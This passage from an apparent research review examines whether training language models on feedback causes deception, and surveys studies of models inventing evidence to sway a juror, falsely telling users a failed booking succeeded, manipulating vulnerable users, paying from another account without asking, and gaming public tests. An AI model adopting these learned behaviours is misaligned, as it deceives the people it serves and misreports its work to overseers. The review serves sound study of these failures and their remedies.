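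Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested a similar idea with references to court cases and scientific papers. An invented reference looks the same as a real one to a reader who doesn't look it up, so training for approval could favour invented references as well as real ones. Naboulsi put 900 questions to open models at different stages of training. Asking for citations raised the rate of fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in models with post-training than in models without it. Post-training is the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and satisfy preferences. Asking for citations also had a much larger effect than asking for an equally long answer.

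To see what a careless evaluator would reward, Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on surface features such as the number of citations, with no information about whether the citations existed. It scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. Post-training was also expected to raise fabrication most on the questions where inventing a source was most tempting, but it did not. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because a model that follows instructions would also produce more citations on request, and the study did not vary the reward.

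A more direct test in El and Zou's simulation would be to show half of the simulated customers the product listing along with the pitches, then train a separate model on each half's choices and critiques. If the mechanism is right, the model trained on the informed customers' feedback should invent less about the products.

But giving the audience the listing might not be enough. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that language models can recognize fabricated statistics in isolation but don't use that ability when they combine several sources. The models gave statistically impossible confidence intervals the same weight as valid ones, and responded mainly to whether the text sounded like careful analysis. A simulated customer would probably need explicit instructions to compare each claim with the listing.

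### Whether real customers would object

El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and may penalize fabricated information, which could reduce the misalignment. Their test with human participants cannot show whether this happens, because the participants had no listing to check the descriptions against and so were in much the same position as the simulated customers.

Some evidence suggests that simulations overstate how well aggressive selling works. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated and real customers at 595 points in sales conversations. After a pitch, 75.2% of the simulated customers kept considering the purchase, compared with 45.3% of the real ones. After an attempt to close the sale, 10.7% of the simulated customers resisted, compared with 18.9% of the real ones, though this difference was barely significant. A model trained on the simulated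 reactions would learn to push harder than real customers tolerate. These results are about sales pressure, not false claims, so they are only indirect evidence about invented materials.

The problem may extend to simulated audiences in general. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that simulations often predict the direction of an effect correctly but are much less reliable at predicting its size. So El and Zou's finding that populist language wins votes may well hold for real voters, but the size of the increase after training could be quite different.

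Real buyers can also complain once the product arrives. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace in which language models write product listings and the platform has access only to complaints, some of them mistaken. Under competitive pressure, the models invented attributes in 63% to 80% of listings even when instructed to be honest. They invented far fewer when complaints lowered their ratings and sales, but only if the system also inserted a note after each fall in rating prompting them to reconsider their behavior. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not have the same effect.

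In El and Zou's simulation, the feedback arrives before anyone has received the product, so complaints of this kind can't correct the model. Yang and colleagues' marketplace study also suggests that GPT-4o's figures of 1% to 4% for misrepresentation might be too low. Their simulator has a record of every product's true attributes, so it can identify each invented one. However, their sellers also had more reason to invent attributes, because they saw only some of the true ones and had to compete with rival listings.

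### Two disputed labels

Populism accounts for the most flagged messages, but it is also the harm that is least clearly misalignment. El and Zou accept that populism can reflect genuine public sentiment. They count it as misalignment because populist language often oversimplifies issues, undermines trust in institutions and divides people, and because the model adopts it merely to win approval.

Those may be good reasons to dislike such speeches, but they don't show that the model departed from its task. The task was to write a compelling statement that stayed faithful to the candidate's biography, and some candidates are populists. In one biography from the dataset, the candidate promises to fight regulations "that are crushing small businesses", so a faithful statement could easily set off the probe. GPT-4o flagged about a quarter of the statements even before training. In El and Zou's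 example, the baseline model calls the candidate a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while both trained models refer to the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. The trained models reported the candidate's views accurately if that accusation was in the biography, and misrepresented the candidate if it wasn't. The probe doesn't distinguish these cases, but it could if it checked whether the charged language went beyond the biography.

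The study's subtitle also uses the term "emergent misalignment" in an unusual way. El and Zou cite work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. That result was surprising because the harm spread from one domain to another. El and Zou looked for harm only in the kinds of messages they had trained the models to write. Making up a product's material in a sales pitch is closer to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while failing at its real purpose.

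El and Zou's models might also behave worse outside their tasks, but testing this would require a careful control. *The Moltbook Files* used Betley and colleagues' questions to test models trained on Moltbook posts, and the models' alignment scores fell to between 70% and 80%. The scores of models trained on ordinary Reddit posts fell by a similar amount.

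## Experiments that reward persuasion without critiques

Language models can learn to fabricate without written critiques. In several experiments the training signal was only a number or a thumbs-up, and the models still learned to invent evidence, lie about bookings or mislead the other side in a negotiation. These experiments show how much harm can arise without critiques and which remedies reduce it. None of them compares such a signal with critiques, so we can't tell from them whether critiques add to the harm.

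### A prosecutor rewarded for changing a juror's mind

Wei and colleagues used trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, for the years 1674 to 1913. Each of the 1,221 cases has a fixed list of evidence. One model plays the prosecutor and argues for conviction over three rounds. Another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays the juror and reports after each round how likely it thinks the defendant is to be guilty. The researchers trained two prosecutors, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 cases for 100 steps of GRPO and tested them on the other 100. The reward was

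reward = juror's final belief in guilt − initial belief + a small bonus for correct formatting

This is an outcome-only reward, because it does not depend on how the prosecutor changed the juror's mind. The prosecutor's prompt does include the instruction "Be honest about what you present."

The fixed list makes fabrication easier to measure than it is in an open debate, where an unfamiliar claim might be true. An auditor model compared each argument with the list, counted the invented claims and looked for 11 misaligned strategies. Some of these are distortive, such as fabricating evidence or misrepresenting a real item, and others are coercive, such as dictating what the juror should believe.

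When the juror started at 10% belief in guilt, the untrained Qwen3-4B shifted its belief by an average of 0.49 and the untrained Qwen3-8B by 0.37. Training raised both figures to 0.86. The largest possible shift was 0.90, so the juror ended about 96% sure of guilt on average. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose much less, by a little over 25%.

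One case concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained Qwen3-4B cited to the juror a handwritten note that was not in the evidence. It also cited surveillance video from a public house, although the trial was held no later than 1913, before such video existed. It wrote that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%".

The juror had little chance of resisting this. It knows the charge but cannot see the evidence list, and it is told that the prosecutor may hold evidence back but that whatever the prosecutor reveals "is always true". A juror that follows those instructions has to accept the video. Inventing evidence therefore works very well, so it isn't surprising that reinforcement learning made it more common. The increase would probably be smaller in a real court, which has a defence lawyer and a judge who can read the file.

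A more sceptical juror led to more fabrication. About 73% of Qwen3-4B's games contained a fabricated claim after training with a juror who started at 50%, and nearly all did after training with one who started at 10%. The sceptical juror's instructions call for "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence". If the list contains no such evidence, the prosecutor can satisfy the juror only by making it up.

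The prosecutor also receives these demands in words, because the juror explains its decision after each round and that explanation is in the prosecutor's context when it writes the next argument. Although critiques are not part of the reward, the model may therefore have learned to answer each objection with whatever evidence was missing. Wei and colleagues did not test a prosecutor that receives no explanation, which would show how much the objections contribute.

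The habit carried over to two other tasks without further training. In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient about energy levels. Both trained models made more false claims in these tasks, and the number from Qwen3-8B more than doubled. A larger prosecutor, Qwen3-14B, showed a similar pattern in the trials.

### How reliable is the auditor?

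Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was the juror, the auditor and, in a later experiment, the source of penalties. If it has a blind spot, the prosecutor could learn to exploit it and the audit would miss this. Wei and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they repeated the evaluation with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the juror. That makes it less likely that the prosecutors had learned only one juror's quirks, but it does not test the auditor.

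Computer science doctoral students reviewed the auditor's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. Reviewing existing verdicts tends to produce higher agreement than labelling the games from scratch. The 30 games came from untrained models and models trained with penalties, and none came from the models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most. The auditor's instructions also exclude statements about missing evidence, but the researchers' example of a fabricated claim, that nobody reported seeing a phantom on a certain night, is such a statement.

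These are good reasons to treat "more than six" as approximate, but they give much less reason to doubt the increase itself, which is large and appears in every model the researchers trained this way.

### Which strategies go with success

Wei and colleagues also examined which strategies influenced the juror, using 8,800 games and a list of 42 strategies, 31 of them legitimate. A strategy might look effective only because a better model used it or because it came up in easy cases. To correct for this, they took the juror's final belief and the record of which strategies the prosecutor used, subtracted from both the average for each combination of model and prompt and the average for each case, and then correlated what was left.

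Misrepresentation, belief coercion and fabrication were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher final belief, and their use grew the most during training. Logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point) were also associated with success, so the model could probably have earned a high reward honestly. However, the reward did not favor honest strategies over dishonest ones.

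Even after the adjustment, these correlations may not be causal. A longer or more forceful argument might contain more strategies of every kind and also persuade better. The same model also judged both the strategies and the defendant's guilt. An experiment that added a single fabricated item to otherwise identical arguments would provide stronger evidence.

### Lying or mistaken?

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. To find out whether the prosecutors knew, the researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then asked the model at each of these stages whether each claim about the case was true. In one version, the model read only the evidence and the claim. In the other, it read the trial up to the point where the claim had appeared, and the judge then interrupted with a question that the model had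 to answer truthfully.

Claims from later in training were easier to recognize as false, but models from later in training were worse at recognizing any given set of claims as false. The models also made more mistakes while still playing the prosecutor than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications are partly deception and partly hallucination.

The test can't measure the share of each. A model that correctly rejects a claim when asked about it may not have considered whether the claim was true while writing. In the courtroom version, a wrong answer might be another attempt to win the case. The decline under direct questioning is the more worrying result because it suggests that training for persuasion also damaged the model's ability to check facts.

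### Other rewards without critiques

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained models on an even simpler signal, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from simulated users. It used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had safety training and behaved well in nearly every setting, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. An early test with a variant of expert iteration, which is close to repeated rejection fine-tuning (RFT), gave similar results.

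In one setting, the model tries to book a ticket, the booking tool fails, and the user cannot see the error. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users describe an urge, such as wanting to take drugs, and approve of answers that encourage it. The model learned to give such answers.

The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the training result alone is not very surprising. The result with a mixed population is more informative. When only 2% of the users in the therapy setting were open to this kind of manipulation, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful advice only to them, so it would have looked safe in tests on typical users.

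*Used Car Salesbots?*, a bargaining study, trained agents with a reward that did not depend on approval. A buyer and a seller exchange messages and price offers, each with a private price limit. The trained agent's reward is its share of the gap between the two limits, or zero if there is no deal. GPT-5.2 rated honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 is an outright lie and 2 is withholding information without lying. Training Qwen3-8B as a buyer lowered its score by 0.35, and training it as a seller lowered it by up to 0.72. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money.

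This is weaker evidence of learned deception than it first appears. The researchers report that the trained agents' messages stayed bland and that mainly the prices they offered changed. A seller who asks far more than the goods are worth may be bargaining hard rather than lying, and the judge's score doesn't cleanly separate the two. The losses are clearer. When one model learned to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gains fell by up to 14% of what was available.

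Two studies found no clear increase in deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, a customer-service agent first has to show that it knows what the customer is owed. It then handles the request under pressure to save the company money. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of these conversations before training. After GRPO training toward the outcome the company preferred, the rate was 2 percentage points higher (95% interval −6 to +10).

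That training was brief, at 50 steps on a small adapter, and the interval is consistent with a moderate increase. The customers, unlike Wei and colleagues' juror, could also look up the company's policy and their own record. They caught 68% of the lies before training. Lying may have earned less reward there because the audience could check, but the study did not vary the customers' access during training, so this is only a plausible explanation.

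*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the other null result. It used the house-viewing task and measured belief misalignment, which is how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs away from the facts. Training Llama-3.1-8B with KTO on task success alone barely changed belief misalignment, from 0.42 to 0.44, but task success fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Because the training made the model worse at the task, we can infer little from it about what a more successful seller would have done.

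These results make it hard to blame critiques for the basic problem. The clearest harm appears where the evaluator is missing a relevant fact or approves of something harmful, and a numerical score can pass on that error as well as a written critique can. Fabrications in the Old Bailey experiment grew far more than did the misrepresentation El and Zou measured after training with text feedback (TFB), but the tasks, training methods and measures all differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the two signals.

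### Guidance, demonstrations and penalties

Wei and colleagues tested several remedies with the sceptical juror. They first listed all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. They then also fine-tuned the prosecutor on demonstrations, using 614 games in which the auditor had found no misaligned strategy. The games came either from the model itself or from GPT-5.4-mini. Finally, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the auditor found. The table gives the change in misaligned strategies per game.

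| Remedy | When measured | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | Before reinforcement learning | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean games | Before reinforcement learning | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Before reinforcement learning | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Guidance and penalties | After 200 steps | −56.7% | −55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and penalties | After 200 steps | −72.1% | −60.5% |

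The gains from guidance and demonstrations faded once the models trained on belief shift alone, though those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In some games, the model correctly noted in its reasoning which strategies the prompt prohibited, then used them in its argument. El and Zou's instructions to stay faithful to the source failed in a similar way.

Penalties worked better, but they reduced the gains in persuasion. With guidance and penalties, belief shift improved by only 27.3% for Qwen3-4B and 26.0% for Qwen3-8B. Starting from GPT-5.4-mini's games raised this to 31.0% and 48.5%, still below the roughly 75% and 130% from training without penalties. Some of that difference reflects honesty rather than a defect in the method, because a prosecutor with a weak case shouldn't be able to convince a careful juror. The best combination reached a balance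 between persuasion and misalignment comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies. Fabrication and other distortions were harder to remove, perhaps partly because the penalty depends on whether a strategy appears in a game, not on how often. Six invented claims therefore receive the same 0.3 penalty as one. A first fabrication also still increases the net reward if it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. Penalizing each invented claim would be a simple change, since the auditor already counts them.

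The auditor that trained the penalized models also grades them, so part of the improvement could come from arguments it fails to flag. Williams and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success. The model instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which the filter caught less often.

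### Recognizing fabrication without avoiding it

If prosecutors fabricate partly because they can't tell real evidence from false, teaching them the difference should help. Wei and colleagues tried this by adding a second term to the training loss:

loss = GRPO loss − weight × (average of log p(correct label | conversation, claim))

The label is "true" or "false". The training claims included real evidence and the models' own fabrications. Fabrications averaged about ten words and real evidence more than thirty, so a model could have learned to tell them apart by length. To prevent this, the researchers added paraphrased evidence and evidence with one detail changed. They set the weight so that the second term's gradient was a quarter as large as the first's.

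The model became almost perfect at identifying fabricated claims but used almost as many misaligned strategies per game as before. Models trained with penalties used fewer misaligned strategies but did not get significantly better at detection.

This bears directly on feedback modelling, because the added term has the same form as the one Song and colleagues use. Learning to predict critiques seemed to improve the answers to their puzzles, where the critic and the reward were aligned because a mistake the critic described also lost the model its reward. The two conflicted in the trials, where a claim marked false in the judgment was still rewarded if it convinced the juror, and the reward had the stronger effect.

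A developer therefore shouldn't expect a model to become honest just because it can predict what an honest critic would say. The result is less reassuring about TFB, where the two signals favor the same behavior. If an audience praises an invented detail and picks the message that contains it, predicting the praise and imitating the winning message reinforce each other.

This conclusion has two limits. A one-word label contains much less information than a critique, which could also explain what the evidence does support. The comparison counts kinds of strategy, not instances, so it would not show a fall from six fabricated claims to two.

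Researchers can change a model's behaviour by acting directly on the knowledge inside it. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity in honest and deceptive runs. Adding this difference to the model's activity during runs that seemed likely to become deceptive raised the share of honest outcomes from 50.0% to 71.6%. The method was rather imprecise, as only 35 of 48 previously honest runs stayed honest.

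### Remedies from other settings

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to stop harmful training data from affecting a model's answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on bad medical, legal and security advice. Two defences stood out for the 7-billion-parameter model. Mixing in 5% of carefully selected harmless examples cut misaligned answers to general questions by an average of 94.3%, and using a persona vector cut them by 96.6%. The vector pushes the model's internal activity toward "evil" during training so that training doesn't have to shift the weights in that direction.

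Neither result transfers easily to persuasion. With the selected examples, misaligned answers to general questions after medical training fell from 19.8% to 1.5%, but misaligned medical answers stayed at about 52%. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted a defence that lets a model learn whatever narrow task its customer chooses. In a sales or courtroom model, however, false claims within the task are the main problem. The persona vector reduced harm within the task in some domains, but it interfered with reinforcement learning. GRPO normally raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With a weak persona vector, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a strong one it fell to 38%.

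A penalty for diverging from the original model reduced harm inside and outside the task, but it also prevented the model from learning an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. Wei and colleagues already used a weak penalty of this type in training, and fabrication still rose.

Remedies can also hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after further training on harmless data, models can appear safe on ordinary questions but misbehave when a question contains cues from the original harmful training. Williams and colleagues added safety data to their training mix, up to 75% of the total in some runs. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved the models' scores on standard safety tests.

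Abdulhai and colleagues had more success by rewarding accuracy in the conversation itself. A judge model that knew the true features of the house estimated how far the seller had misled the buyer, and training rewarded the seller for low scores. With PPO, belief misalignment fell from 0.42 to 0.11, a reduction of about 74%. The researchers report a 77.6% reduction because they compare the result with a different version of Llama, which scored 0.49, rather than with the model they trained.

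Task success fell considerably, from 0.52 to 0.40, although the researchers call the drop insignificant. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations lowered belief misalignment less, to 0.25, but kept task success at 0.52. If that result holds up, a seller can become much more accurate without losing buyers.

### A critic that knows the facts

In these experiments, the judges that knew the facts had to give their judgments as numbers or labels. Wei and colleagues' auditor lists every invented claim, but the penalty reduces that list to a yes or no. None of the studies trained a model on such a list.

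Self-distillation would be a natural way to do so. If the critique of the theft case were "the evidence contains no surveillance video", training could target the words that introduce the video, whereas the existing penalty lowers the score of the whole game. The experiment with labels suggests that only predicting such a critique would have less effect, at least while training still rewards conviction by any means.

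In the customer-service study, a judge that could see the policy labelled each completed conversation as honest or deceptive. Fine-tuning Llama on the conversations labelled honest hardly changed its rate of lying, which went from 47% to 45%. Fine-tuning on conversations in which customers received what they were owed cut the rate more, from 51% to 40%. Surprisingly, training on the judge's labels made the model's lies more successful, whether the researchers selected for honesty or for deception. In conversations without a business incentive, the success rate rose from 41% to about 76%, though the intervals were very wide.

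The critic would also need a procedure for checking claims. Wei and colleagues found that a judge model could not reliably spot fabricated evidence when asked to. It did better when it had to match the argument to numbered items of evidence and then list specific facts that appeared in none of them. Pradhan and Goley similarly found that models often fail to use their ability to recognize false statistics. Giving the juror the evidence might change little unless the juror also had to compare each claim with that evidence.

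Facts alone would not fix every bad reward. A user who could see the failed booking would stop rewarding the false confirmation, but a user who wants encouragement to take drugs already knows the relevant facts. That case needs a critic with better standards, which could come from the principles that Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding to the teacher's prompt. When nobody knows the facts in advance, later complaints can serve as a noisy check. Yang and colleagues found that a penalty for complaints must allow for the usual rate of mistaken ones, because otherwise it also punishes honest sellers.

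The Old Bailey setting would allow a direct test of both questions. Researchers could train four prosecutors, two with a juror who can see the evidence and two with a juror who can't. In each pair, one prosecutor would be trained on the juror's written explanation and the other on its reported belief. If training on the explanation raised fabrication only when the juror couldn't see the evidence, the harm would come from the juror's lack of information. If it raised fabrication in both cases, the written feedback itself would be a more likely cause.

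## Experiments in which critiques change outputs but not weights

A model can also use a critique without any training. It writes something, receives text about it from a person, a program or another model, and tries again using that text. In the phone example, the customer's complaint could lead to a new pitch, or to a new line in the model's instructions such as "state what the case is made of". Loops like this can improve results a good deal, but in some experiments they also led to more toxic posts and unauthorized payments. Training can't be the cause because the weights never changed.

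### How an optimizer rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimizer that keeps a pool of candidate prompts and repeats five steps:

1. The optimizer picks a prompt from the pool, favouring prompts that have the best score on many validation tasks.
2. The model attempts a few training tasks with that prompt.
3. An evaluation program returns a score for each attempt along with some text, such as a compiler error or a list of unmet criteria.
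4. A language model reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and the text, works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
5. The model attempts the same tasks with the new prompt. If the average score rises, the prompt joins the pool.

When the budget runs out, the optimizer returns the prompt with the best average on the validation tasks.

One example is a system that answers a question by searching for documents twice. The starting prompt for the second search was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimized prompt is several hundred words long and contains instructions to look for whatever the first search missed, not merely paraphrase the question. It also includes a case in which the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the query should ask about the whole Madeira archipelago.

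*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) uses a simpler loop. It keeps a single best version, compares each new version with it, and adds the evaluator's written reasons to a record even when the new version loses. TextGrad, an earlier optimizer, works only from the latest version.

### Prompts against weights

Both studies compared their optimizers with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues took the GRPO scores from the GEPA study, so the table contains only one set of GRPO runs. All scores are out of 100.

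| Test | Baseline model | GRPO | GEPA | Feedback Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 38.8 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 60.0 |
| Using an outside model without leaking private details (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
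| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | not run |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | not run |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tests and used far fewer attempts, between about 1,800 and 7,100 per task compared with 24,000.

GEPA edits prompts instead of weights and also uses text that GRPO never receives, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the text. MIPROv2, a prompt optimizer that relies on scores, helps to do that. Its average gain over the baseline model was 2.6 points, against 9.6 for GEPA, which suggests that the text matters. But much of GEPA's lead comes from how it searches. When Agrawal, Tan and colleagues made GEPA always revise the best prompt so far, its average gain on the first four tests fell from 12.4 points to 6.1, close to MIPROv2's 6.3 on the same tests.

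Song and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they ran Feedback Descent with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Feedback Descent trailed GRPO in seven of nine comparisons and trailed their two methods for training on critiques in all nine. Accuracy on the three logic puzzles barely changed, ending at 5.5%, 0.5% and 3.5%. Feedback Descent beat GRPO on short stories, scoring 8.25 out of 10 against 6.83, and by about one percentage point in one of the mathematics comparisons.

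The studies used different models and tasks, and each got better results with its own method, so neither settles the question. A better prompt plausibly helps when the model has the necessary skill but doesn't know what the task requires. The lesson about Madeira and a judge's taste in stories are both examples of such missing knowledge. Llama could hardly solve the puzzles, and no instruction seems to have changed that. Two other results fit this explanation. AIME was the one test on which GRPO beat GEPA, and Hübotter and colleagues found that self-distillation solved more hard coding problems than a long conversation with the same kind of feedback.

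A prompt optimizer will optimize for a bad goal as readily as a good one. When Agrawal, Tan and colleagues reversed the reward, GEPA found a prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt still stated the task correctly but added trivia about honey and sleeping dolphins. With this prompt, most answers were just the placeholder from the formatting instructions.

### Posts refined for engagement

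The best-known evidence of side effects comes from Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), who studied models that act on the results of their own earlier outputs in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. They define in-context reward hacking as occurring when a feedback loop increases both the measure the model is optimizing and a harmful side effect. Pan's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), reprints the work.

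In the main experiment, GPT-4 wrote a tweet about a news headline in the style of an outlet such as Fox News or MSNBC. In each later round, it tried to write a more engaging tweet than the current one. GPT-3.5 chose between the two, and the winner became the starting point for the next round.

Over about ten rounds and 100 headlines, the average engagement score rose, and so did toxicity as measured by the Perspective API, a widely used classifier. Toxicity stayed low in absolute terms, with averages between roughly 0.04 and 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. One sequence began with a tweet sharing "Tragic news" of a deadly crowd crush in Seoul. By round 11, the tweet blamed "FAULTY leadership" and warned readers that "it could be YOUR city next". A toxicity score reflects the tone of that accusation but doesn't measure whether it was true.

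When the researchers repeated the experiment with three sizes of Claude 3, the larger models wrote tweets that were both more engaging and more toxic. Telling GPT-4 to write a tweet "that is not toxic" reduced the effect but did not remove it. Toxicity also rose when four agents competed and each started from the most engaging tweet of the previous round, a setup close to the competition El and Zou had in mind.

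The feedback in this loop was only "more engaging" or "less engaging", a binary signal expressed in words, so the experiment can't show what a written reason would have added. GPT-4 also received a new request for a more engaging tweet in every round, and these requests alone might have produced much of the escalation. Replacing the feedback with random verdicts would be a simple way to test this.

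A second experiment used more informative feedback. Agents carried out tasks with simulated tools, some of which returned error messages. In one case, an agent had to send someone money but received an error because the account balance was too low. It tried to add funds, received another error, looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of those without asking. GPT-4 rated how badly the agents broke the user's implicit constraints, and it tended to rate the violations as more severe after each error.

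Later steps of a task might be riskier anyway, but Pan also reports a test that varied how often the tools failed, and GPT-3.5 broke more constraints when failures were more frequent. This is better evidence that the error messages caused the behaviour, although an agent that meets more errors also takes more steps, which gives it more chances to do something wrong. The messages described an obstacle and left the model to find a way around it, much as "too vague about the material" leaves the sales model to come up with a material.

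### Essays refined for a model judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested a loop with full written critiques. (Jane Pan led this study, and Alexander Pan led the one above.) They started with 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of a model criticized and scored each essay, and another copy revised it. The researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays with the same rubric. Three people scored each version, and none saw two versions from the same sequence of revisions.

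When GPT-3.5 both revised the text and judged it, its scores rose well above those from human raters. The human raters saw little improvement after the first revision, and their scores fell in the last round. Only their scores for grammar and punctuation kept rising.

A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the preceding conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. This suggests that the original judge's scores didn't differ from the human ones simply because GPT-3.5 is a poor judge of essays. The gap appeared when the writer and the original judge both saw one earlier round or both saw three, but it was no longer statistically significant when one saw more rounds than the other. Pan, He and colleagues think that a shared context leads the writer and judge to misread the rubric in the same way.

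With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still inflated, but they were closer to the human scores, which rose in the later rounds. This might suggest that the problem fades as models improve. The Claude 3 results point the other way, though they concern a different failure. The essays got no better by the standard the judge was supposed to apply. The tweets did become more engaging, but the harm was to something nobody was scoring.

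El and Zou's simulated customers compare new pitches with no shared history, so this form of inflation should not affect their results. It would be a concern for anyone who trains a model on critiques from a long conversation with a copy of itself.

### Newer models

Later models can still learn to cheat within a conversation. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller versions sometimes gamed a task's specification after repeatedly reflecting on their own attempts. Earlier research had produced such behaviour, including editing the reward function, by training models on a series of easily gamed tasks.

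*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) measured a similar gap on a larger scale. Agents built on three frontier models repeatedly revised code after seeing how it performed on public tests, and the researchers checked the code on hidden tests. The public score rose but the hidden score did not in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms. The overall rate rose from 26.4% after ten steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures probably include ordinary overfitting as well as deliberate cheating, since the measure counts both.

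The researchers also had agents criticize their own work, at random or after a suspicious jump in the public score. In some cases this reduced reward hacking on the chip code by 17 to 19 points, but it had no consistent benefit for the algorithms and sometimes made things worse.

### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to El and Zou's. Two agents bid for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder meets the budget but needs 21 days, and the other meets the deadline but charges $6,500. GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders write. Another copy of GPT-4o compares their claims with their true profiles.

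After a session, the agent learns whether it won and reads the client's feedback. It then analyses the result and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues ran this cycle only once, so "evolution" means a single revision. The table shows the results before and after that revision for agents whose instructions did not mention deception.

| Model | Win rate | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
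|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 3.46 → 3.92 |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 3.26 → 3.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 3.06 → 3.54 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 3.54 → 3.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 3.02 → 3.42 |

Success and deception both rose in all six models, but the agents were already lying in nearly every session. The average win rate rose more than sixfold, while false claims per session rose by only about 10%. The models that gained the most wins also did not add the most false claims. Qwen had the second-largest gain in wins and the smallest increase in false claims. Most of the improvement, if it is real, must therefore come from something other than more false claims, such as more persuasive lies or better presentation.

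The improvement may not be real. The "before" figures are identical to those from a separate test in which each bidder made a single pitch, whereas the evolving agents had five-turn sessions. In the single-pitch test, neither bidder won more than 12% of the time, even though the client had to name one of them as the winner. In longer sessions without evolution, the two bidders' win rates add up to 100%, as they should, so the average bidder won half the time. Compared with that average, the evolved agents' win rates of 20% to 48% are not obviously an improvement.

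Ying and colleagues also guided the revision in ten scenarios, with three of the models. Advice to deceive produced strategies that carried over well to nine new scenarios, where Gemini and Qwen won every contest. Qwen won 67% after advice to be honest. But the instructions in this part of the study explicitly allowed misrepresentation, and the advice to be honest didn't work very well. Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session after receiving it, compared with fewer than four after a neutral revision. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how a truthful bidder would do.

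### Whether the effect outlasts the critique

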